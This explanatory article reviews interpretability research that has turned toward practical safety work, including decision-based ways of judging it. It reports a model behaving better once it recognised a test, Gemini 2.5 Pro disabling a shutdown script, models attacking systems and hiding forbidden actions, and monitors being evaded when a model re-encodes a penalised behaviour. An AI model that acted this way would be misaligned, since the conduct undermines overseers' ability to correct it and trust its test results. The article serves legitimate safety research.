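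Their main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need a full account of the model to discover that the 0% result was misleading.

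Researchers can sometimes explain a large model's behaviour without looking inside it. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Methods that look inside the model take a lot of resources at that size, so they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

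The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and that experience also contributed to its change of direction. It improved the autoencoders' reconstruction scores but could not tell what a better score meant for any practical purpose. Its prediction that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data proved mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person.

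A measurable task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such statements but miss strategic deception. One commenter objects that the approach discourages important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity but differ on how many. They think too much of the field already does.

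### Monitoring and finding causes

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, but over the past year has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it continues some basic research.

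Lindsey's strongest reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations could still detect something missing from the text. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to know what led to these incidents.

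An investigation of this kind can succeed with an incomplete explanation. If a model attacked a website, investigators know what it did and have the context it acted in. They can form a hypothesis about the cause, change the suspected part of the context or the activations, and see whether the model still attacks. They don't need to show that the model has no other dangerous tendencies.

Monitoring future behaviour is harder, because a monitor can miss anything its designers did not anticipate. If training penalises whatever the monitor detects, a model can lower the penalty either by dropping the behaviour or by representing it in a way the monitor does not recognise. Another of Gao's commenters considers this the main limit on practical interpretability and thinks a deeper understanding might be more robust. Outsiders usually can't examine the model's activations, so they also have to rely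 largely on the developer's account of an incident.

### Judging explanations by decisions

Orgad and colleagues argue that people should judge interpretability research by whether it leads to useful actions that nobody would otherwise have taken. By this standard, which could apply to all three approaches, a strong result specifies the action precisely and includes evidence that it works.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model would cost €100 million, and a delay that fixes any flaw would cost €10 million. The expected cost of an immediate release is €20 million, so the company should delay. A reliable explanation that revealed whether the flaw existed would let the company delay only when necessary. This would lower the expected cost from €10 million to €2 million, so the explanation is worth €8 million. An explanation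 that only lowered the estimated chance of a flaw to 15% would be worth nothing for this decision, even if it were true, because the company should still delay.

This standard also requires comparing interpretability with simpler alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark cited by Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. In a more successful case, researchers used influence functions to remove harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data and achieved the best results to date with only 33% of the original data.

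Some research would look worthless by this standard when it first appeared. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that the discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Olsson and colleagues had been trying to explain how transformers learn from context, and a reviewer in 2022 would have struggled to name a decision that their work improved. Orgad and colleagues accept that such exploratory research is valuable even without an immediate use.
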